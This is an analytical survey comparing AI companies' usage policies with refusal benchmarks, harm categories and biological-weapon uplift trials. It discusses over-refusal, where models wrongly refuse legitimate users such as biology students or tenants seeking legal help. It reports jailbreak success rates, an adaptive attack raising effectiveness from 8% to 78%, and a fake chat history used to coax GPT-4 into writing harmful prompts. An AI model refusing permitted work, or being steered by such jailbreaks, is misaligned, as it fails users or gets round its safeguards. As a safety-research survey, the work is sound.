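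The main difference from the Western policies is in societal harm. The first three items on the Chinese list are inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, and undermining national unity. All three count as societal harm because the wording refers to damage to the state. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes some of the Chinese requirements as censorship. Anthropic's clauses on societal harm protect elections and power grids, and none of them protects a government from criticism. Anthropic also forbids users to identify content for a government to censor, so the label "societal harm" covers some rules that are close to opposites.

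The standard also weights its categories, which usage policies don't. A provider must have at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider must also have at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system and its "heroic martyrs", so a model that avoids politics altogether would fail that part. The Georgetown researchers who published the English translation question how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

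Klyman found that Baidu's and DeepSeek's 2024 policies banned subverting state power and damaging the honour of the state, in language taken directly from official guidance. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found that the two companies' policies covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's 2023 rules for generative AI. Companies may also influence the state's rules, since DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud are among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard.

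The English version of DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026), last updated in March, has no clause on state power or national unity. Most of its prohibitions, such as those on bullying, pornography, discrimination and impersonation, would be normal in a Californian company's policy. It also forbids violations of "business ethics" and the use of "algorithms, data, platforms, etc." for monopolistic or unfair competition, in almost the same words that the Chinese national standard uses under commercial violations. A foreign user who read only these terms would learn little about what the model must avoid when answering questions about Chinese politics.

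### Hacking, illegality and rival models

A quarter of Anthropic's clauses, nearly a third of OpenAI's and almost half of SpaceXSI's name none of the six kinds of harm.

Eight of Anthropic's 22 residual clauses come under its heading on computer and network systems. They forbid acts such as exploiting software flaws, writing malware and knocking websites offline. Most of them depend on whether the system's owner has given permission, since a security tester and an attacker may run the same program. Anthropic explicitly allows authorised testing. Hacking can lead to almost any of the six kinds of harm, from a stolen diary to a hospital without power, but these clauses mention only the computers.

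The clauses on illegality are short and broad. Klyman found that all 30 developers banned content that breaks the law. Such a clause covers many harms and makes some of the more specific clauses legally unnecessary. This category also includes OpenAI's clause against building tools that give advice requiring a licence when no licensed professional is involved, because what it forbids depends on licensing law.

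The third residual category covers clauses that protect the provider. This is SpaceXSI's largest category, with 11 clauses against acts such as reverse engineering, scraping, jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's safeguards) and offering the service in unsupported regions. Anthropic has eight such clauses, including one against paying with stolen cards.

Several of these clauses restrict distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival can use it to copy some of an expensive model's abilities cheaply. Such bans were already common in 2024, when Klyman found that six developers banned training on their outputs and another 16 banned using their models to build a competing service. In November 2026, OpenAI gave distillation its own section of four clauses, though its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this as a clarification of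 existing restrictions.

OpenAI justifies the section on safety grounds, arguing that training on its outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but the wording of the ban fits a commercial motive better than a safety one. It applies to models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own. Someone could train a dangerous model for a purpose that doesn't compete with OpenAI without breaking this rule, while a carefully safeguarded competitor would break it.

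By contrast, DeepSeek expressly allows users to train other models on its outputs, and Meta changed its licence in July 2024 to allow the same, which Klyman suggests may have been a way to gain market share. Not all Chinese developers agree with DeepSeek, however. Databricks' *Terms of Use* for the Kimi models, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, forbid customers from using the models to train competing systems.

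Clauses that protect the provider can also affect the people who test models. Anthropic forbids people without authorisation from bypassing its safeguards by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", and OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing". Running a refusal dataset means sending a model hundreds of harmful requests, so an outside researcher who runs one could plausibly break either rule. OpenAI permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" in its section on training, but doesn't explain in the policy how this differs from unsolicited testing. When Klyman wrote, none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers, and more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work.

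### Why companies ban what they ban

Existing law explains much of the pattern, especially why rights violations rank first. More than 40 of Klyman's 127 categories concern content that may be illegal, such as defamation, fraud and drug sales. The wording of some clauses comes from statutes. The EU's AI Act prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to their "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", and Anthropic uses nearly the same phrase in its clause on predatory practices. OpenAI's bans on social scoring, on inferring emotions at work or school and on predicting crime from a person's profile all correspond to practices that the Act prohibits. Like DeepSeek, Western developers copy state rules, though they copy different ones.

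But the law doesn't require most of what the policies contain. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found that companies' policies covered more categories of risk than the regulations of the EU, the United States or China. The AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only 7 of the study's 45 mid-level categories. Anthropic bans generating erotica and OpenAI bans using its services for political campaign work, though no general law in the United States stops an adult from reading erotica or working for a campaign.

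Liability is a related motive. Klyman argues that usage policies shift responsibility for harm from the developer to the user, and the contracts support this. Meta's Llama licences made users cover the company against claims by third parties. DeepSeek's terms do the same, and also make users solely liable when they rely on its outputs for important decisions about people. Liability gives a company a reason to have a policy, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's has 88 clauses. A company worried only about lawsuits could ban illegal use and make the user pay in two sentences. Mistral came close to this on some subjects. In 2024 it had no specific rules on societal risks and relied on its general ban on illegal content.

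Klyman found that more developers explicitly banned misinformation (26) than child sexual abuse material (21). Since child sexual abuse material is far more clearly illegal and harmful, Klyman infers that some companies respond more to political and reputational pressure than to harm or liability. I find this only partly convincing. Klyman recorded a category only if the policy used near-identical words, and every policy also banned illegal content, so the developers without a specific clause had still banned child sexual abuse material. Misinformation is mostly legal, so a policy has to name it to ban it, and the gap could come entirely from how the policies were drafted.

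Commercial interest is the clearest influence on these policies, and it affects more than the bans on distillation. OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier, and now allows national security work that it has approved. In Klyman's sample, the developers that banned political content were all startups, while Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule. Developers of downloadable models banned an average of 24.5 categories, compared with 20 for developers that kept their models on their own servers. Klyman's explanations include that a long list is less of a burden for developers of downloadable models, because they often can't enforce it against individual users, and that standard licences come with a ready-made set of restrictions.

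These motives often lead to the same clause, so a list of clauses can't fully separate them. A ban on fraud, for example, follows the law, limits liability and avoids bad headlines. The best test cases are clauses where the motives conflict, and those clauses have often followed the commercial motive.

### Why a longer list isn't a stricter one

Anthropic's policy has five clauses on elections and OpenAI's has one. Anthropic's clauses cover deception, disruption and voter suppression, so a candidate could use Claude to write an honest leaflet. OpenAI's clause is stricter because it prohibits all political campaigning and lobbying.

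The weapons bans follow a similar pattern. OpenAI bans developing, buying or using any weapon, including conventional ones, in a single clause. Anthropic bans roughly the same activities in more detail, using six clauses. SpaceXSI also has a single clause, but it names only biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction, so only its general ban on critically harming human life could cover a rifle. OpenAI and SpaceXSI get the same score in the count, although OpenAI's clause covers many more kinds of weapons.

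Detail can help users tell what is forbidden. A user who reads Anthropic's policy can see that it bans fake product reviews, while a user who reads OpenAI's has to infer that they count as deceit. Davidson and colleagues complain that vague terms leave researchers guessing whether their work is allowed. But precise terms can also prohibit too much. Anthropic's ban on systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, could rule out ordinary academic work on sentiment.

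How strict a rule is also depends on whether anyone enforces it. Klyman reports that Google, when asked for a transparency study, disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Of the 14 developers that took part, 10 disclosed some details about enforcement, and only 7 said whether they give users a reason when they act against them. In the worst recent failure that Davidson and colleagues describe, users got Grok to produce sexual images of children in the winter of 2025–26, although xAI's terms already forbade sexualising children. The researchers found that users had reported the problem, apparently before the company's own systems caught it.

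## What the refusal datasets contain

Researchers have written prompts to test models on a wide range of harms, but the early datasets mostly covered social bias. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 25 published before 2022, 14 dealt with bias against social groups, and 13 of those covered gender. Over the whole period, 53 datasets covered several aspects of safety, 33 covered bias, 25 covered some other single aspect, 23 covered moral and social values, and 10 had other purposes.

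Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 datasets and found that 113 are only in English. About half of the datasets consist of handwritten prompts, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few come from real conversations. Röttger and colleagues worry that the growing number of datasets built around jailbreaks may represent skilled attackers well but miss vulnerable people who mean no harm.

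### How researchers build a dataset

Researchers first choose categories, usually by adapting existing ones or drawing on company policies. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses five of the six risk areas in an early version of Weidinger's taxonomy. It omits the one on automation, access and the environment because it assumes a text-only model that cannot operate other software. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and used the summary as a guide. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) merged the categories of ten earlier datasets and had GPT-4 sort the old prompts into the merged list. They then read the prompts that fitted no category and revised the list until four authors agreed that it needed no more changes.

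People who build refusal datasets need harmful prompts, but well-trained models tend to refuse to write them. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for harmful questions, it tended to decline, even when they explained that the questions were for research. They instead gave it a fake chat history in which it had already listed some, then asked for more. They also rewrote or discarded questions that could be innocent, such as "How can I scare someone?", which an adult playing with a child might ask.

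*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a more expensive method. To build the AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, paid three suppliers to write prompts spread evenly over 12 hazards. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for harmful material, and others imitate one who tries a simple excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher, but none imitate an expert attacker.

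Researchers choose a judge and tell it what counts as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues fail a model that clearly tries to do the harmful task, even if the code it writes doesn't work, because they want to measure its safeguards separately from its skill. Xie and colleagues fail any answer that gives substantial help, even if it opens with a warning that the request is unethical. Ghosh and colleagues are more lenient about medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, and pass any such answer that includes a disclaimer. The judge ignores accuracy in these fields, so a model can pass with bad medical advice if it also suggests seeing a doctor.

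AILuminate's judge is itself a group of language models. MLCommons keeps the details secret, since a developer who knew them could use the same judge as a filter and get a perfect score. Each model in the group estimates the probability that a response is safe or unsafe, and its uncertainty is the entropy of those two probabilities:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where c is "safe" or "unsafe"

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 when a model assigns equal probability to "safe" and "unsafe", and 0.06 when it assigns 99% to one of them. MLCommons can adjust an entropy threshold to make the judge stricter or more lenient. It chose to let as few unsafe responses through as possible, so the judge wrongly fails many safe ones.

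The grades are mostly relative. MLCommons divides a model's percentage of unsafe responses by that of a reference model, the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good" and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". If the reference model gives unsafe responses to 2% of prompts, a model that does so for 0.9% earns "Very Good". Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, at 0.1% unsafe responses.

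### Seven datasets

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has prompts for each of the 314 risks in the AIR 2024 list. Language models drafted 5 to 10 base prompts per risk, and people edited them. The researchers then produced two variants of each base prompt, one in an uncommon dialect and one that appeals to authority. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe the trial version of AILuminate as unfit for assessing real systems. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from a Beijing group, is the newest of the seven, and its tests range from hate speech to self-replicating AI. Its content-safety part has six categories. Nearly all the failure rates published for that part, for prompts sent without a jailbreak, are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts in each category.

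| Dataset | Year | Prompts | Categories | Prompts per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | 2023 | 939 | 12 | 28 to 136 |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 510 | 7 | 73 on average |
| MLCommons v0.5 | 2024 | 43,090 | 7 tested, of 13 | 6,156 on average |
| SORRY-Bench | 2024 | 440 | 44 | 10 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 2024 | 5,694 | 314 | 15 to 30 |
| AILuminate v1.0 (official set) | 2025 | 12,000 | 12 | 1,000 |
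| ForesightSafety Bench (content safety) | 2026 | about 300 | 6 | about 50 |

A dataset with many prompts can still miss some kinds of harm. MLCommons made the 43,090 prompts in its trial version by combining sentence fragments in templates, and they covered only seven of its 13 hazards. SORRY-Bench has about a hundredth as many prompts but covers 44 subjects.

Small categories also make failure rates hard to estimate precisely. If a model answers all 10 prompts in a SORRY-Bench category safely, its true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With 50 prompts, all answered safely, the upper limit is about 6%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.3%. These figures assume that the prompts are a random sample of what users might ask, which handpicked prompts are not.

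### Which kinds lead

Xie and colleagues sorted the prompts of ten earlier datasets into their own 44 categories and found far too many on fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes, and too few on self-harm, personal data and crimes against animals. Self-harm had less than a third as many prompts as fraud.

The next table applies the sorting rule used for the policies to the category names and definitions of five datasets. For AIR-Bench, it uses the 16 second-level categories. The numbers in brackets are counts of Do-Not-Answer questions.

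| Primary kind | Do-Not-Answer | HarmBench | AIR-Bench | AILuminate | ForesightSafety | Total categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights violation | 2 (207) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Deception | 4 (245) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Physical injury | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Offence | 2 (81) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Distress | 1 (67) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Societal harm | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
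| Residual or mixed | 3 (339) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 12 (939) | 7 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 53 |

Rights violations have the most categories, while distress and societal harm have the fewest. Some assignments are debatable. For example, AILuminate's definition of defamation requires a false statement, so a coder could move it from rights to deception. Deception leads in Do-Not-Answer only if it includes 50 questions in which the user treats the chatbot as a human. Without them, deception has 195 questions and rights has 207. But no single move would take rights out of first place in the overall total, or put distress or societal harm above offence.

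The rights total would be even larger if it counted prompts. AIR-Bench has at least 15 prompts for each of the 132 privacy and discrimination risks in the AIR 2024 list, which come from combining categories. These risks account for at least 1,980 of its 5,694 prompts, or over a third. HarmBench has 100 prompts on copyright alone, about a fifth of the set.

A dataset with a zero in the table may still have prompts on the subject under a broader category. AILuminate puts fraud, scams, threats and psychological abuse under "nonviolent crimes", together with theft, drugs and hacking. It gives one grade for all of them, so a reader can't tell from the grade whether a model that helps with scams also helps with threats. The "illegal activities" categories in Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench have the same drawback.

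### Why the datasets differ from the policies

Rights violations also rank first in the Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI policies, but the policies and the datasets emphasise different rights. OpenAI's policy has six clauses on privacy, while the ten datasets Xie and colleagues examined had few prompts on personal data. Those datasets had many prompts asking for stereotypes, which the policies rarely treat as a separate subject.

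Zeng and colleagues checked three leading benchmarks against 45 risk categories from policies and regulations. HarmBench covered 12 of the 45, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older datasets, covered 32. None of the three covered automated decisions about people, non-consensual nudity, deterring people from voting, disrupting social order, sowing division or unfair market practices. They also lacked prompts on discrimination against protected groups, such as asking a model to reject job applicants of a certain religion, which is different from asking it to write an insulting stereotype.

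Several of these missing harms depend on context. A request to assess a loan application looks harmless, and it breaks a rule on automated decisions only if no human will review the answer. Researchers can write this context into a prompt, but doing so takes work that a prompt about making a bomb doesn't require. Zeng and colleagues expanded a one-line request about loan eligibility into a scenario with a named bank customer, a $50,000 loan, an income, a credit score and a debt ratio. Their prompts typically went through two or three rounds of manual editing.

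Researchers also deliberately remove ambiguous requests. Mazeika and colleagues excluded what they call dual-intent behaviours, such as writing encryption functions, which serve both security software and ransomware. Wang and colleagues wanted only questions that a model should never answer, because refusals are easy to recognise, and they accepted that this might bias their selection. These choices make scores cleaner but remove the cases where a policy's wording matters most, since many of Anthropic's clauses on hacking depend on whether the system's owner has agreed.

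Harms that arise only from many users or many messages are even harder to test. AILuminate sends a model one prompt and judges one response. Yet 50,000 invented comments could ruin a public consultation, even if each does almost no damage alone and contains nothing objectionable. Ghosh and colleagues list environmental impact as "untestable" by their method and leave the cumulative effects of repeated conversations to later versions. Judging single responses limits the testing of societal harm most, but also of distress that builds up over weeks.

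Dangerous instructions are relatively easy to write, but prompts that are easy to write can exaggerate the danger they test. One of HarmBench's creators tried to complete 20 requests from each of three sets using only Google, spending 10 minutes on each request. They completed 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct and 50% of those from AdvBench, two older datasets, but none of HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with background material such as a profile of a particular voter. Attacks on models also succeeded considerably more often with these contextual requests, so datasets of short, generic instructions may make models look safer than they are.

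### Results by category in 2024 and 2026

Zeng and colleagues ran AIR-Bench on 22 models in 2024. Average refusal rates ranged from 15% for Databricks' DBRX Instruct to 89% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Models refused hate speech requests most consistently. They least often refused requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law, and even the Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of those. Refusal rates were also low for automated decisions and political persuasion.

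A single model's refusal rate could vary widely between the finer categories. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 70% of requests for automated decisions overall, but more than 90% of those on social scoring and insurance and fewer than 20% of those on housing and employment. Across models, requests about cutting oneself got fewer refusals than requests about suicide or eating disorders.

A low refusal rate does not always mean a model is dangerous. AIR-Bench gives full marks only for a refusal and none for detailed help, even with an ethical disclaimer, while AILuminate accepts medical advice that carries a warning. The same cautious answer to a question about blood pressure could therefore fail AIR-Bench and pass AILuminate. Anthropic's current policy allows many high-stakes uses if a human reviews the result, so refusal is often the wrong thing to test for under that policy.

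Developers have since replaced all 22 of those models. Tong and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, first with plain harmful prompts and then with five jailbreak methods. The averages below cover the 18 models in their content-safety results.

| Category | Average unsafe-response rate, plain prompts | Average unsafe-response rate, jailbreaks |
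|---|---|---|
| Sexual content and minors | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| Privacy and data misuse | 3.9% | 13.5% |
| Hate and expressive harm | 1.4% | 11.1% |
| Illegal and malicious use | 1.2% | 10.1% |
| Physical and psychological harm | 0.4% | 12.2% |
| False and misleading information | 0.4% | 8.3% |

On plain prompts, failure rates are close to zero, and two Claude models and Llama 3.3 had no failures. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's 26% failure rate on privacy prompts accounts for more than a third of the privacy average. With about 50 prompts per category, a difference of one or two points between categories means little.

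Jailbreaks change which kinds of harm have the highest rates. Sexual content has the highest rate on plain prompts and the lowest under attack, while physical and psychological harm goes from joint lowest to second highest. Individual models vary even more. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 4% overall to 33%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 1% to 30%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better under attack than on plain prompts. Anyone who ranks kinds of harm by how well models handle them therefore needs to say which type of prompt they used.

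A near-zero rate can also hide rare failures, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly sent models about 90 prompts based on AIR-Bench, at several levels of output randomness. Models with similar scores on a few tries had substantially different failure rates over many tries. If a model fails 1% of the time on a given prompt and each try is independent, someone who sends the prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure. Broadwater also counts gibberish as a failure, so those rates include more than unsafe responses.

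### Harmless prompts that models refuse

Researchers have built separate sets of harmless prompts to measure over-refusal, including XSTest and the larger OR-Bench. Anthropic reported XSTest results for Claude 3.5, and Röttger and colleagues found the test in three of the nine popular benchmark collections they reviewed. But the LLM Safety Leaderboard, one of three collections in the review that deal only with safety, had no test for over-refusal.

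Wrongful refusals are most likely when the same knowledge is useful to both honest and dishonest people. Mazeika and colleagues found dual-intent requests throughout the older sets of supposedly harmful prompts. One example asks for instructions on inserting custom DNA into a virus, which many students and researchers could use, and they plausibly far outnumber the attackers. Training a model to refuse every prompt in such a set teaches it to refuse these legitimate users too. Anthropic's decision to cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% suggests that wrongful refusals also occur in products. Physical injury and computer security are therefore the most likely subjects for wrongful refusals, although these examples don't establish a rate for either.

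In other fields, people disagree about whether a refusal is wrong. Xie and colleagues found that, of more than 50 models, only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice. A cautious company might want a model that does this, but a tenant facing eviction probably would not.

*A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2024) extends Do-Not-Answer with questions that a model should sometimes answer. Because refusing is no longer always correct, judges work through one to five questions specific to the risk. One is whether publishing the response in a given country or religious setting might break government policies or laws. A correct answer can therefore count as a violation in some countries but not others, so the over-refusal rate depends on where the judge imagines the user to be.

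### Training and testing on the same categories

Developers train models with the same kinds of prompts that researchers use to test them. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes the open model K2, expands a 2023 taxonomy of 60 categories, apparently the one behind Do-Not-Answer, to more than 120. Six annotators wrote about 1,200 training prompts for these categories, and the team added existing public safety datasets. If K2 later did well on Do-Not-Answer, that would show that it had learned those categories, but it would be much weaker evidence about harms that the taxonomy leaves out.

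The problem can arise because a model has memorised the test prompts or because it was trained on other prompts in the same categories. To guard against memorisation, MLCommons keeps AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts secret, publishes only a tenth of a separate practice set, and holds other prompts in reserve. Secrecy doesn't prevent training on similar prompts, since AILuminate's hazard definitions are public and its practice and official prompts are random draws from one pool.

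Safety training is meant to make models refuse harmful requests, so it is reasonable to train them on the categories a test covers, but a good score on those categories doesn't show that a model is safe in general. Tong and colleagues suggest that models do well on the familiar categories because developers have built those risks into training data and filters. In their tests of dangerous scientific knowledge, a newer subject, average failure rates for plain prompts were around 25%, compared with 12% or less for every model on the familiar categories. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because dangerous scientific questions are also harder to tell apart from legitimate ones.

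Jailbreaks also provide evidence that a model can learn to refuse a request in its usual wording but still comply when the wording changes. In a small study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval automatically adjusted its attack prompts to the model under test, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

The datasets also depend on one another. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 sets from 2024 took some or all of their prompts from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before. A subject neglected in the early datasets can therefore easily stay neglected. AIR-Bench also depends on one of the 22 models it tested. GPT-4o helped write the prompts, drafted the judge's instructions and acted as the judge. The AIR-Bench researchers checked its verdicts against their own and got a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by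 chance. This result supports the judging, but it can't reveal harmful requests that the models did not write.

HarmBench and AIR-Bench took some or all of their categories from usage policies. Rights violations rank highest in both the policies and the datasets, but because of this overlap, the agreement is weak evidence that they are the most common harm. Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, found that taxonomies of harm are often based on existing benchmarks. They recommend basing them on observation and studies with real users, which could add harms that neither the policies nor the older datasets mention.

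## Physical injury

A language model can contribute to an injury by helping someone who means to hurt others, giving someone bad advice that they follow, or controlling a machine that injures someone. The clauses counted under physical injury deal almost entirely with deliberate harm. Developers address bad advice and machine control mainly by setting conditions on permitted uses, and a count of prohibitions leaves out most of those conditions.

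### Weapons and violence

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all ban weapons work, but their bans differ in scope. Anthropic forbids work on anything "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force", including targeting software and the fitting of weapons to drones. It widened these rules in the version that took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company drew on misuse seen over the past year, including weapons development. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the change, says Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude for software that guides or controls weapons.

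OpenAI bans "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Read literally, this clause covers any procurement. Anthropic forbids buying weapons only when the purchase is illegal, so a hunter could ask Claude which rifle to buy. SpaceXSI names only "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction". Other weapons fall under its general rule against "critically harming" human life.

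Anthropic bans promoting or facilitating any act of violence against people, animals or property, and OpenAI bans "terrorism or violence". Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all forbid promoting self-harm in some form, though SpaceXSI's policy covers it only through the words "yours or anyone else's" in its rule on human life.

OpenAI makes exceptions for national security, but its agreement with the US Department of War rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems.

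### Advice and machines

Anthropic allows Claude to be used for diagnoses and treatment recommendations if a qualified person reviews them before they reach anyone who might rely on them, and if the recipient knows that AI helped produce them. General information, such as how a treatment works, is exempt. The rule fits a clinic that builds a product on Claude much better than it fits a person at home who asks Claude about their own chest pain, since no one reviews the answer before that person reads it. OpenAI similarly requires anyone building a tool that gives tailored medical advice to involve a licensed professional.

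Anthropic's rules for machines are new in the 2026 policy. They apply when equipment acts on a model's output without human approval, and they cover six kinds of equipment:

- vehicles, drones and mobile robots in places where people may be present
- machinery that can strike, crush or drop a load on someone
- equipment that controls heat, pressure, high voltage or hazardous substances
- devices that act on the body, such as a drug pump or a surgical instrument
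- safety systems, such as fire suppression and emergency shutoffs
- industrial processes in which a fault could injure workers or the public

Suppose a café lets Claude run a robot arm that serves hot drinks. A qualified employee must be able to watch the arm and stop it at any time. If the internet connection fails, the arm must stop or hold a safe position. The arm itself or a separate controller must enforce any limit on speed or force, so that the model can't override it. Household devices are exempt if, within their built-in limits, they can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

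OpenAI has no comparable list. It requires human review before a model takes high-stakes actions that affect people's safety, in areas including medicine and "product safety components."

### Why a few clauses get the strictest enforcement

Physical injury accounts for 11% to 15% of the clauses in the four policies counted earlier, yet it includes biological weapons, which Anthropic guards against with some of its strongest filters. In September 2026, the company published a report on five cases. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes them as cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the users, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

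A biological weapon could kill far more people than a fraud or a forged photograph. A company also can't take back working weapon instructions once its model has given them out, whereas it can ban a spammer after a thousand messages and still prevent the next million. Filtering answers before they go out is therefore more useful for weapons than for most other subjects.

Developers have also tied their safeguards in this field to a measure of danger called uplift, which is how much better people perform when they can use a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 Anthropic trial in which uplift was 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Such trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under a stricter safety level, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use,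 In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

The strictness is narrow, however. Most of the other rules on injury depend on ordinary monitoring and on the model's own training.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines requests for help with a weapon, but not whether its answers would have helped anybody. Capability tests measure the quality of a model's answers without showing how often it refuses. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on computer-based biology work, found that the leading models matched or beat human experts, but it excluded refused samples from the analysis.

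*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what models write when they don't refuse. The researchers had 23 models act as agents preparing test cases for safety classifiers, and gave them no jailbreaks or harmful examples. The models produced 80,539 harmful texts in 15 categories, including 4,759 on weapons and mass harm, 4,678 on violence and extremism, and 4,591 containing high-stakes advice. Among the texts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, the largest cluster concerned biological agents and toxins. The researchers told the agents to vary their subjects and make each round more severe, so the mix of harms doesn't show what users ask for or what models would write unprompted.

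The collection shows that a binary refusal score hides large differences between failures, because it counts a vaguely menacing answer the same as a step-by-step plan. But Ma and colleagues scored how harmful a text appeared, not whether its instructions would work, and they cite earlier research in which many apparent jailbreak successes turned out to be hallucinated. The sample also consists mostly of smaller, cheaper or open models and includes none from Anthropic.

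### Uplift in the laboratory

An uplift study compares people who have access to a model with similar people who don't. *BioTIER* (2026), a refusal benchmark for biology, describes such studies as a direct test of the threats that safeguards are meant to prevent.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. According to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, an OpenAI model had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties before the trial, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work.

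The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use both AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through tasks that together simulate the production of a virus. They got safety training but no protocols or coaching. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

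Four people with models finished the core sequence of tasks, against five with the internet alone:

uplift = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% ≈ 0.79

A ratio below 1 means the group with models did slightly worse. But there were only nine successes in all, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

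The trial's near-null result may already be out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks of the participants who had access to models. For one task, the original analysis had recorded 56 people as choosing the right materials, a step that requires no manual skill. They found that only 29 had used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so poor manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Bad advice from the models explains some of the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

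Uplift was already large on work done entirely at a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did even better, which suggests the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

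### The objection from public information

Critics of weapons refusals argue that the refusals prevent little injury because the information is already public. Google alone was enough to answer at least half of the requests in two datasets older than HarmBench. Early uplift studies also support the critics. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two of them. In a trial by OpenAI with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI help. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in *MIT Technology Review*'s Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

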